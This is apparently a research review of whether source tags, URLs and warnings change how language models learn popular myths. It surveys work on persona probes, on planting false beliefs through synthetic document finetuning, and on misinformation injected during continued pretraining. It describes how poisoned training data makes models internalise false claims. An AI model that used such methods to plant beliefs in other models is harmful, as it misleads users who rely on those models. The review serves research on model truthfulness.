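An address can also change how many questions a model gets right. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address and no worked examples. Adding the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, raised the score to 60.9%. Using the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, lowered it only to 53.6%.

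If the model had learned that 4chan is unreliable and imitated it, a larger drop would be likely. The trivia site may have helped because its pages contain questions followed by their answers. The address would then indicate what kind of document the model is completing, but give little information about whether the text is true.

Made-up addresses also helped. When Gao and colleagues invented one for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for the science questions, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the standard model's rose only 0.1 points. No training pages came from these sites, so the model must have relied on the words in their names. Developers can use this effect, but it suggests that a myth-repeating site with a respectable name could benefit too, at least where the model has seen few of its pages.

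The topic and format tags, which had not sped up training, turned out to steer well. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues exaggerated the effect of a tag by running the model with and without it. Let ℓ(c) be the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens given the tag, and ℓ(∅) the scores without it. They sampled from

$$\ell(\varnothing) + \gamma\,[\ell(c) - \ell(\varnothing)]$$

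Setting γ to 1 is the same as using the tag alone, and higher values push the text further towards the tag. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 prompts about health from 1 to 10. With a tag for health articles and γ at 1.5, the average rating rose from 8.01 to 9.07. The standard model's average stayed at about 7.7 under the same treatment. The ratings combined correctness with coherence, reasonableness and relevance, so the model may only have become better at staying on the subject.

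Their examples suggest that this was at least part of it. Under a tag for personal blogs about fashion, with γ at 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". That tag was absurd for the question, but a sensible tag did not guarantee accuracy either. Given the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" by crediting the city with discovering insulin and the X-ray. Insulin was discovered in Toronto, and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in Würzburg. The address made the model write about medicine, but the accuracy of what it wrote was still limited by the abilities of a small base model.

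### Scores on myths

Most of these measurements have little to do with myths. Zellers and colleagues measured perplexity and human raters' impressions, and Allen-Zhu and Li counted stored facts. Both papers from EPFL used loss, probes, steering and nine benchmarks, none of which was TruthfulQA. None of the five papers tested whether a model had internalised a particular false claim, for example by checking whether it used the claim in a related task.

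The only direct evidence on myths is in Gao and colleagues' detailed results for TruthfulQA, one of their ten benchmarks. They used it in multiple-choice form and tested the MeCo models after the cooldown, without an address in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size and corpus | TruthfulQA, standard | TruthfulQA, MeCo | Ten-benchmark average, standard | Ten-benchmark average, MeCo |
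|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion, DCLM (half the data) | 35.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 | 58.4 |

At 1.6 billion parameters, tagging helped on all three corpora. At the other three sizes it made no difference or did slight harm. With 817 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two, so the small losses are weak evidence that tagging hurts. The 7.5-point gain on C4 is less likely to be due to chance. Models trained on C4 also did worst overall, and a supporter of tagging could argue that tags matter most where the text is least carefully filtered. Testing that would require runs at other sizes on C4.

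The scores during training are less encouraging. As the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model went from 32 to 160 billion tokens of DCLM, its TruthfulQA score fell from 38.6% to 35.2% while its scores on most other benchmarks rose, as one would expect of a model learning imitative falsehoods. The MeCo model's score fell from 41.8% to 38.5% over the same stretch. The tagged model was ahead throughout, but its score fell by almost the same amount, so the tags don't seem to have slowed whatever caused the decline.

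The gains also don't increase with the amount of information about sources in the tag. With full addresses, the MeCo model scored 35.6% on TruthfulQA, hardly better than the standard model. It scored 38.6% with topic labels, as good as with domains, and 38.1% with only endings such as "org". If the model were learning which sites to trust, full addresses should work about as well as domains, because they contain the domain.

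Gao and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA with an invented address, www.factcheckfun.com, in the prompt. The address raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5% to 40.1% and the standard model's from 35.2% to 37.1%. Since the standard model gained slightly more despite never having trained with tags, the improvement probably came from the words "fact check", which either model could use.

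## The case that models work out reliable sources without tags

If models learn in ordinary pretraining to infer a passage's source from its style and its other claims, tags would mostly repeat information the models already have. A developer could then get truthful answers by choosing the right prompt or by finetuning on a few true answers.

### Authors in untagged text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting text well involves guessing what its author believes. Suppose a document claims that rutabagas are sentient. To predict the next sentence, a model has to guess what else a person with that belief would say, even though the belief is false and rare in the training text. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer rough representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what the models write.

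A toy encyclopedia illustrates both claims. A third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, a third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions that its author believed. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on 10,000 of these articles without indicating who wrote them.

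The articles the network wrote matched the three kinds of author in about the right proportions, with 31% fitting an A author, 33% fitting a B author, and 36% that could only have come from someone who believed both sets. A linear probe on the network's activations partway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A articles, it wrote A propositions 89% of the time. The average activations worked much like a control token, although the training text contained no tags.

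Andreas argues that we should not expect a model trained on authors who disagree to have beliefs of its own, because the beliefs belong to whichever author it is imitating. On this view, a model could treat the mirror superstition as true in one context and false in another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole believes the myth.

The best real-text example Andreas reviews is a 2017 experiment in which a model was trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its neurons still distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, and setting that neuron by hand changed whether the model wrote praise or complaints. CTRL needed a star rating in its control code to do the same.

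Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3's truthfulness depended on the prompt. 58% of its answers were true when the prompt attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith", compared with about 38% with an ordinary prompt and fewer than 20% with one full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed answers to the test questions, so the model must already have had some of the true answers available.

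Andreas still suggests annotating even a small number of documents with information about their authors' beliefs and goals, because learning a hidden variable without any labels often goes wrong and a few labelled examples can help a great deal. Andreas mentions CTRL and Grover as signs that such annotation could work.

### The persona hypothesis

To form a general notion of truth, a model would have to connect sources that are reliable on different subjects. Knowing who wrote a passage is not enough to tell whether it is true, because a model might learn how the CDC writes about vaccines without learning which sources are reliable about mirrors.

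Joshi and colleagues propose that models do this by grouping sources into personas. They assume that pretraining text comes from a two-step process:

$$\theta_{\text{agent}} \sim p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid \lambda_{\text{persona}}), \qquad x \sim p_{\text{text}}(\cdot \mid \theta_{\text{agent}})$$

Here λ describes a persona, θ describes an agent (a source such as the BBC, with its beliefs and style), and x is a statement. Agents that are usually truthful share a persona, so their values of θ lie close together. The *New York Times* and the BBC, for example, hold similar beliefs and write in similar styles.

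The hypothesis has two parts:

1. Models infer from the context whether a text comes from a truthful or an untruthful group of agents, represent that persona in their activations, and write text consistent with it.
2. They can do this only if the truthful agents in the pretraining text really do share a persona, meaning that their text has features in common.

### Tests on a real model

Joshi and colleagues tested the first part on Alpaca, an instruction-following model from 2023. They gave it the TruthfulQA questions and recorded its activations before it answered. A second model then graded each answer as truthful or not. They trained linear probes on half the questions to predict the grade from those activations, and tested the probes on the other half.

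The probes reached an F1 of about 65%, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. They did better as Alpaca processed more of the question, while probes on the fixed instruction before it did no better than chance. The probes also beat chance within five of the six largest categories, so topic alone does not explain the results. Since Alpaca had not yet generated an answer, the probes were probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

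The effect is modest, however. The probe's accuracy was about 70% at best, and always predicting an untruthful answer would have been right about 61% of the time, because Alpaca answered untruthfully that often.

In a second test, the researchers finetuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining 164 questions, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. Human graders were stricter but found the same pattern, with the rate rising from 32% to 58% or falling to 7%.

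The questions were factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality wouldn't help a model answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of questions the researchers had left out of the finetuning, and a quarter of the finetuning data worked about as well as all of it. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions did not help. Joshi and colleagues conclude that finetuning on true answers teaches the model few new facts and mainly makes it use a truthful persona it already has.

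This conclusion is hard to establish with TruthfulQA because the correct answer is often "no", so a model could score better by saying "no" more often, without learning anything about truth. The researchers therefore also tested 83 questions from another set of common misconceptions. On these questions, finetuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure. Finetuning on false answers lowered it to 31%. So there is stronger evidence that a model can switch to an untruthful persona than that it can switch to a truthful one.

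### Arithmetic with and without a truthful group

To test the second part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on invented arithmetic, where they could decide which agents agreed with each other. Every line named an agent and gave an equation:

$$a \mid x \;\text{op}\; y = z$$

Each operator had a true reading and a false one. If the true reading is addition and the false one is subtraction, "3 op 2" equals 5 under the true reading and 1 under the false one. Truthful agents used the true reading at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time.

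In one version of the data, some agents were truthful on every operator and others on none, so the truthful agents formed a cluster. In the other, each agent was truthful on some operators and untruthful on the rest, with little overlap between agents. The data still included true equations for every operator, but no group of agents was truthful on all of them.

The main test used seven agents and four operators. In the training data, agents A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only the first three. The researchers then tested the model on equations in which these four agents used the fourth operator. With a truthful cluster in the data, the model gave true answers for G, which had been truthful on the first three operators, and false answers for D, which had been untruthful on them. Without a cluster, it gave false answers even for G. The agent in the training data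 that most resembled G was wrong about the fourth operator, and the model followed that agent.

A short calculation shows why the cluster matters. Let r be an agent's record on the first three operators. Then

$$p(\text{true on op}_4 \mid r) = \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda \mid r)\; p(\text{true on op}_4 \mid \lambda)$$

Suppose half the agents are truthful and use the true reading 90% of the time, and the other half use it 10% of the time. If an agent writes one true equation for each of three operators, the odds that it is truthful are 9 × 9 × 9 to one, or 729 to one, and the chance that it gives a true answer on a fourth operator is almost 90%. If being right about one operator were unrelated to being right about another, the three equations would not help predict the fourth answer.

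In web text, too, a model can use a site's reliability on vaccines to judge its claims about mirrors only if sites that are right about one subject tend to be right about the other. Source metadata also depends on this, at least for subjects that a site has rarely covered.

### Two answers in the same model

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model infers the persona first and computes only that persona's answer, or computes both answers and selects one. They trained two probes on the last-layer activations at the equals sign, one to predict the true answer and the other to predict the false one. They also trained control probes to predict the answer an unrelated operator would give. A high score for the controls would mean that the model encoded the answers to every operator, or that the probes had learned to do the arithmetic.

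The table shows how often the probes were right on the fourth operator, which the model had never seen these agents use.

| What the probe predicts | D (least truthful) | E | F | G (most truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.7% | 91.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 47.8% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| False answer | 96.4% | 94.7% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| Control for the false answer | 24.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

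The model encoded both answers whichever agent it was imitating. A probe could recover the false answer 79% of the time even for G, and the true answer 93% of the time for D. This is the closest evidence so far for a model that knows a myth without asserting it. A similar model would encode "seven years of bad luck" while answering that a smashed mirror leaves only broken glass. Encoding both answers could also explain why a little finetuning changed Alpaca so much, since finetuning would only have to change which answer the model selects.

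*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a similar result from earlier work on "quirky" language models, in which probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the models gave wrong ones. Some researchers have taken such mismatches as a sign that models lie, but Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) question that inference in *Cognitive Dissonance*. A more innocent explanation would be that the model selects its answer by persona, responding as the author it is imitating.

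The table is limited as evidence for two reasons. First, no agent in the data was perfectly consistent, so even an ideal model of G must give the false answer some probability. The last layer determines the output, so it must contain some information about both answers. Second, the researchers chose at random which reading of each operator to call true. Nothing about the equations made one reading better than the other, so the model learned which agents agree with each other, and the probes cannot show that it treated either answer as the true one.

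Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that each equation began with an explicit token for the agent, whereas a real model has to infer the agent from the text. A token that names the source is a tag, so the arithmetic results support using source metadata at least as much as they support doing without it. However, the model learned only how each agent answers. This falls short of implicit meta-learning, where a tag changes how strongly a model internalises the text that follows.

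The synthetic setting also made true and false answers equally hard to compute, whereas a real myth is often simpler than its correction. Its truthful agents agreed on nearly everything, while real experts disagree.

The experiments also don't show which features define the truthful group in real text. The features might be superficial, such as a formal style, and a model that relied on them would treat any myth written in sober prose as true. In experiments with planted claims, however, credible-looking sources made little difference. If the grouping instead comes from the verdicts on fact-checking sites, models already learn to distinguish true from false partly from prose notes on reliability, and adding more notes would extend a method that works.

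### Truth without a recognisable style

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a competing explanation that does not depend on style in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Earlier work found that many models separate true from false statements along a single direction in their activations. The paper proposes that this direction arises because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A model that represents "the moon landing was a hoax" as false can then give a higher probability to the next clause saying that the Earth is flat.

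Their toy data consists of pairs of claims, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both claims are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible answers, knowing whether the first claim is true lowers the loss on the second by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is one bit when half the pairs are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even that small gain was enough. With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer model memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 batches of training and at first gave them with full confidence even after a false claim. At around 7,500 batches, a linear classifier could suddenly tell true contexts from false ones, and the model became less confident in its stored fact after a false claim.

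When this small network processes the claim that the capital of France is Rome, its activations combine its stored answer (Paris) with the answer in the text (Rome). If the two agree, they partly cancel and leave a smaller vector. The network then rescales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies whatever remains, including the signal for the next fact. A true claim therefore raises the probability the network gives its stored answer to the next question.

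Ravfogel and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B. In statements about which language someone speaks, the model gave the correct language about 4.6 times lower probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the model's average "true" and "false" activations tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. But they don't claim that large models use the same mechanism as the toy model.

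Like the persona hypothesis, this account has the model infer a hidden property of the source. It has the advantage of not needing a link between wording and truth, so it could work on a myth written in formal prose. To show that falsehoods cluster in real text, the researchers used 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event was certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because labels of this kind usually record how an article presents an event, so an accurate article that denies two rumours would count as a cluster of falsehoods.

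Popular myths pose a larger problem. In the toy data, the true answer is the one that appears most often for each subject, and the false answers are random. In the example of 100 passages, 56 assert the myth, so a model that takes the most common claim to be true would classify the myth as true.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that, in its controlled setting, the training objective did nothing to filter out falsehoods that were consistent with each other. Myths are often consistent in this way. For example, people who repeat the superstition about broken mirrors all say that breaking one brings seven years of bad luck. A model may still learn that two groups of sources disagree, but it needs other evidence, such as a fact-checker's verdict or a tag, to tell which group is right.

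### Personas in larger models

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the hypothesis that large models learn to simulate personas in pretraining. On this view, post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers, so it may inherit some of their mistakes along with their values.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran the most direct test in a large model, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and compared false claims the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, with false claims the character would have rejected. They used probes to measure how true the model represented these claims to be. They also adapted two tests of belief depth from Slocum and colleagues, one that challenges the model ("Many experts disagree") and one that gives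 it a task that depends on the claim.

A system prompt made the model identify as the character every time, but it barely changed how the model represented the truth of the claims. Finetuning on 300 in-character answers had little more effect. The model defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. In one exchange from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model, playing Darwin, asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, it drops the claim but stays in character, replying that the question is beyond his competence.

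This fits the persona hypothesis well, because the model could state a false belief for a character without internalising it. Deeper training had a different effect. In Open Character Training, the researchers first trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's worldview, then on self-descriptions in the character's voice. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow kind of bad text, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

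| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift on the probe (0 = false, 1 = true) | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable, because it concerns different claims and its probe figure covers only falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Still, the model with emergent misalignment had trained on bad advice in another field, so a shift this broad suggests that a persona can affect what a model treats as true. After Open Character Training, the model was also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that its character's era had rejected.

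Sturgeon and colleagues note that the probes may measure how plausible or likely a statement is instead of whether the model treats it as true. A claim's probe score predicted only weakly whether the model would defend the claim, with a correlation of 0.21.

Even without training, a long conversation can change a model's representations more than a single prompt does. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed role-playing and jailbreaking conversations to one of Google's Gemma models. The model's representations of which answers are factual stayed about the same for generic questions but could change dramatically for questions related to the conversation. Extended role-play about a myth might therefore change how a model represents that myth without affecting its other knowledge.

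The historical characters are also an unusually easy case. Llama's training text presumably discusses the aether mostly as a theory that physicists have abandoned, and often names the people who believed in it, so writers had in effect already tagged the claim in prose. Many current myths appear in posts that simply assert them, so a model may be less able to know those myths without asserting them.

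## The case that models learn false claims whatever the context

On a more pessimistic view, training a model on a text makes it more likely to treat the text's claims as true, and signals about who wrote the text or how reliable it is make little difference. A model might correctly represent that a passage came from a conspiracy site and still become more likely to treat the passage as true.

The arithmetic of conditional pretraining doesn't rule this out, because it describes only what the ideal model writes under each tag. A real model approaches that ideal through many small changes to its weights, and it uses the same weights under every tag. Suppose one training step, with learning rate η, raises the probability of a myth-asserting passage x under the tag c. With plain gradient descent, the log probability of the same passage under another tag c′, or under no tag, changes by roughly

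$$\Delta \log q(x \mid c') \approx \eta \, \nabla \log q(x \mid c') \cdot \nabla \log q(x \mid c)$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If the model computes the passage in much the same way under both tags, the two gradients point in similar directions and most of the change carries over. Passages under c′ that state the truth would push the other way. The pessimistic view is in effect a bet that the carry-over is large, because the myth is the same sentence whatever precedes it.

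### Planting a claim with 40,000 documents

The best evidence for this view comes from synthetic document finetuning. Slocum and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model that had already finished its ordinary training, and finetuned each copy on one false claim. For each claim, they started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and consequences. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents that fitted the description, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

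The 24 claims fell into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- false but conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

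The first of the three measures of belief depth was generality. To test it on the cake-baking claim, the researchers asked the finetuned models for smart-oven code, safety advice for commercial kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false temperature. Except on some egregious claims, the finetuned models mostly answered as if the planted claim were true.

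The second measure was robustness. Telling a model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense lowered its belief only slightly. Longer reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, switched between the false and the true version partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models held the planted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, so the problem doesn't look likely to go away with size.

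For the third measure, internal representations, Slocum and colleagues added a stricter probe to the standard one. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and looked for any single direction in its activations that separated the false claims from the true ones. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where it succeeded, the model may still have treated the claim as true, because the probe may have detected only the words of surprise that the synthetic documents used unusually often.

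The marker at the start of each document is more relevant to tagging. The researchers left it out of the loss, as MeCo does with web addresses. Combining the marker with the web texts made the models much less likely to bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations, but they still believed it about as deeply. So a tag can change how readily a model mentions a claim without changing whether the model has internalised it.

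### Who makes the claim

To test whether credible sources matter, Slocum and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, edit the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. These three versions implanted the claims equally well.

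The fourth version replaced technical terms with lay language, which lowered belief somewhat. The drop was clearest on a test in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and the false world and picks the correct one. Those descriptions are highly technical, so a model trained on plain documents may have had more trouble connecting them with what it had learned. The edit also made many documents more generic. For both reasons, it's hard to say whether authority contributed to the drop.

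The content of the documents mattered more. In another experiment, the researchers started with poor documents, some with placeholders instead of names, and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree better with the description or state the claim more directly helped a lot, while making them more realistic did little. Training on the finished documents changed the Llama model's beliefs even though the original model rated most of them as obviously machine-written.

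This is discouraging for source metadata, which mainly identifies the speaker. But each model was trained on only one version of the documents, so none was trained on a credible source and a dubious one that disagreed about the same claim.

### Documents that carry a warning

Slocum and colleagues also put explicit warnings at the top of every synthetic document. The shortest said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the claim and identified its false parts. A third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

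The warnings weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked whether a document containing one of these warnings was trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and identified the document as false. Either training didn't engage that ability, or it did and the models learned the claim anyway.

This experiment is the closest test so far of the prose notes that some supporters of tagging propose, and its results count against the proposal. The warnings failed on plausible claims in particular, which is also worrying. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted how well the model learned the claim, accounting for around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Models are likely to give popular myths a fair amount of probability already, so these myths probably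 resemble the claim about Roman concrete more than the one about the inverse cube law.

One change to the context did prevent the models from internalising the claims. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations in which a system prompt gave the false description, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When tested without the system prompt, the model no longer believed any of the four kinds of claim. A similar instruction at the top of documents fully prevented the model from believing only the egregious claims.

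Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction directs the training updates to a role-playing persona rather than the model's usual truthful one. This fits the experiments in which Llama played Charles Darwin without adopting his beliefs. A more mundane explanation is that the model could copy the false answers from the system prompt, so its weights needed to change little. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the longer warning also summarised the claim and gave no such protection.

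### Repetition in continued pretraining

Myths on the web appear alongside corrections, whereas the synthetic documents all supported the same side. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the balance of myths and corrections in *Layer of Truth*, a study of continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished model on newer text to keep it up to date.

They chose 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as that Marseille is the capital of France or that the tiger is the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in the styles of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic papers. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these texts alone for about 12,000 steps. The false version made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts.

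The models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time at a 10% share, 27 to 33% at a 50% share, and over 55% at shares of 90% or more, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The abstract of *Layer of Truth* makes the effect look larger, because it gives the figure of over 55% for all shares from 50% upwards. An earlier version of the abstract also reported flips after minimal exposure, which is hard to reconcile with the 5 to 9% at a 10% share.

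The models seem mostly to have followed the frequencies in their training text, much as an idealised model trained without tags would. With a 10% share of false text, 8% of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers were false, 64% were correct and 28% matched neither version. Of the answers that matched one version or the other, 11% were false, almost exactly the share in the text. At a 50% share, roughly 30% of answers were false and a similar proportion matched neither version, so the true answer kept a small lead.

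Both versions of each fact appeared in all five styles, so a text's style did not indicate whether it was true. The experiment therefore shows that repetition affects what models learn, but it provides little evidence about context.

Churina and colleagues also checked which answer the 3-billion-parameter model favoured at each layer. After training on false text, it still favoured the cheetah over the tiger through about three-quarters of its layers, then switched sharply to the tiger near the end. This looks like another case of a model encoding the truth while asserting a falsehood. But the cheetah question may not be typical, because the middle layers favoured neither answer when averaged over all 52 questions.

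Early in training, the models could generate explanations to support their new false answers. One output stated that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus has four protons (it has two). After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers remained, but the explanations often collapsed into repetition. Such damage would be expected after thousands of steps on 52 facts, but ordinary pretraining on varied text wouldn't cause it.

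False text may also weaken a model's general distinction between true and false. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a probe gave true statements an average score 0.88 higher than false ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Synthetic document finetuning on any one of three false claims reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral dialogue left it at 0.88, but training on maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so some of the reduction may come from any large change of subject.

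### From answers to decisions

A model that reliably gives a false answer may still make little use of it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on plain statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct comparisons, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100% of cases.

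The researchers then had the models play a guessing game. Each game had eight cities, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four. A fixed rule then picked the city that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on the true capitals. Overall accuracy fell by more than that in some models, because contradictory answers often led to a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one.

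This looks much shallower than the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted, and the variety of their documents is a likely reason. When they trained models on paraphrases of a single description instead of many kinds of document, the models gave the false claim just as reliably when asked directly, but used it much less in related tasks. Myths on the web appear in recipes, jokes, news stories and arguments, so models probably learn them more deeply than a list of false capitals.

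Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers mixed in 100 passages, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, then asked the models for summaries and briefings about the fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

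Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in 58 to 67% of answers, whether the number was 24 or 183. Passages that described charges instead of arrests led to no false assertions. What the text said about the fires evidently affected the models, which makes it more striking that changing who made a claim had so little effect in the synthetic documents.

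### The human parallel

People show a similar tendency, called the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a false statement makes it seem truer, even to those who know the right answer. In 2004, Mayo, Schul and Burnstein distinguished two ways of remembering a negation. People can store "not guilty" as "innocent", or as "guilty" with a tag that denies it. If they later forget the tag, they remember only "guilty". Skurnik and colleagues reported in 2005 that older adults who had repeatedly heard that a claim was false were more likely to remember it as true a few days later. They had forgotten the warning, but the claim still felt familiar. Later replications found weaker effects.

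The analogy suggests that putting a warning before a text is an unreliable way to mark it as false. But the warning fails for different reasons in people and in models. In Skurnik's account, people forget the warning over time, whereas the warnings on the synthetic documents were present at every training step and still had little effect on plausible claims. Churina and colleagues use the illusory truth effect only as motivation and don't claim that models work the same way.

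Models also differ in how they respond to repetition. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) repeated statements in simulated social media feeds within a prompt. One of Google's Gemma models then rated them as truer, but OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was mildly sceptical of repeated content.

### One-sided documents

Supporters of tagging can reply that these experiments didn't reward a model for using the context. Every synthetic document about baking gave 450°F, and the ordinary web texts can't have mentioned oven temperatures often. A model that ignored the warnings would therefore predict the documents about as well as one that used them. In a real corpus, some sites repeat a myth and others contradict it, so a model can lower its loss by learning which sites repeat it.

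When training texts conflict, models show preferences between sources. *Formality is Favored* trained Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people, with five texts per person in each of two styles. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons, and a higher probability than the social media version in 60.7%, where 50% would mean no preference. The preference for newspapers over novels held even when the test sentences read like a novel. These preferences are weak, however, since the model still favored the less formal version more than a third of the time.

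The same paper then attributed the biographies to invented newspapers, so the model could have no prior associations with their names. The model showed almost no preference between two sets of newspapers when other texts supported them equally often, but when those texts mostly agreed with one set, it came to prefer that set's claims about people no other text mentioned. *Taken out of context* (2023) found a similar effect in models finetuned on conflicting descriptions of chatbots. The models recalled the description from the source that the rest of the data had shown to be more reliable. These results suggest implicit meta-learning, which a model has little chance to develop from one-sided documents.

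Models also distinguish between sources when those sources conflict in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), they consistently preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. When Slocum and colleagues had a simulated web search return a detailed account of the truth, belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But an account of the false version swayed the original model just as readily, so the models may just defer to whatever the search returns.

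Training on a false claim alongside a tag can also produce a weaker belief. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained on false documents conditioned on a tag gave up the claims more easily under pushback than models given ordinary synthetic document finetuning. However, the tag-conditioned models also trained on far fewer documents per claim.

The egregious claims are further evidence that documents don't simply overwrite what a model knows. These claims were brittle even without warnings. Models answered questions about gravity inconsistently, and they often chose the true description when they saw it beside the false one. Their earlier training had included much physics that contradicted the inverse cube law. A myth that much of the corpus explicitly refutes might be similarly brittle, and then a warning could help.

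The reply explains well why credible names made no difference, since those names never predicted anything. It is less convincing about the longer warning, which spelled out what was false in each document. A model that applied its ordinary understanding of English during training would have had all the information it needed to identify the false claims. If models don't do this by default, the plain meaning of a tag's words may have little effect, and models would have to learn from the rest of the corpus what the tag implies about the text that follows.

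## Whether a model can learn what a reliability tag means

Warnings on false documents may fail because models ignore a tag when they learn from the text below it, or because models could use one but nothing in their training has taught them to. The one-sided synthetic documents about cake baking can't show which explanation is right. A fair test needs data in which the tag predicts whether a statement agrees with the other text the model trains on.

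In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of tagged statements and trained models on it in the ordinary way. The models then internalised new statements more strongly when their tag had previously marked reliable statements. They call this effect implicit meta-learning.

### One alias in two stages

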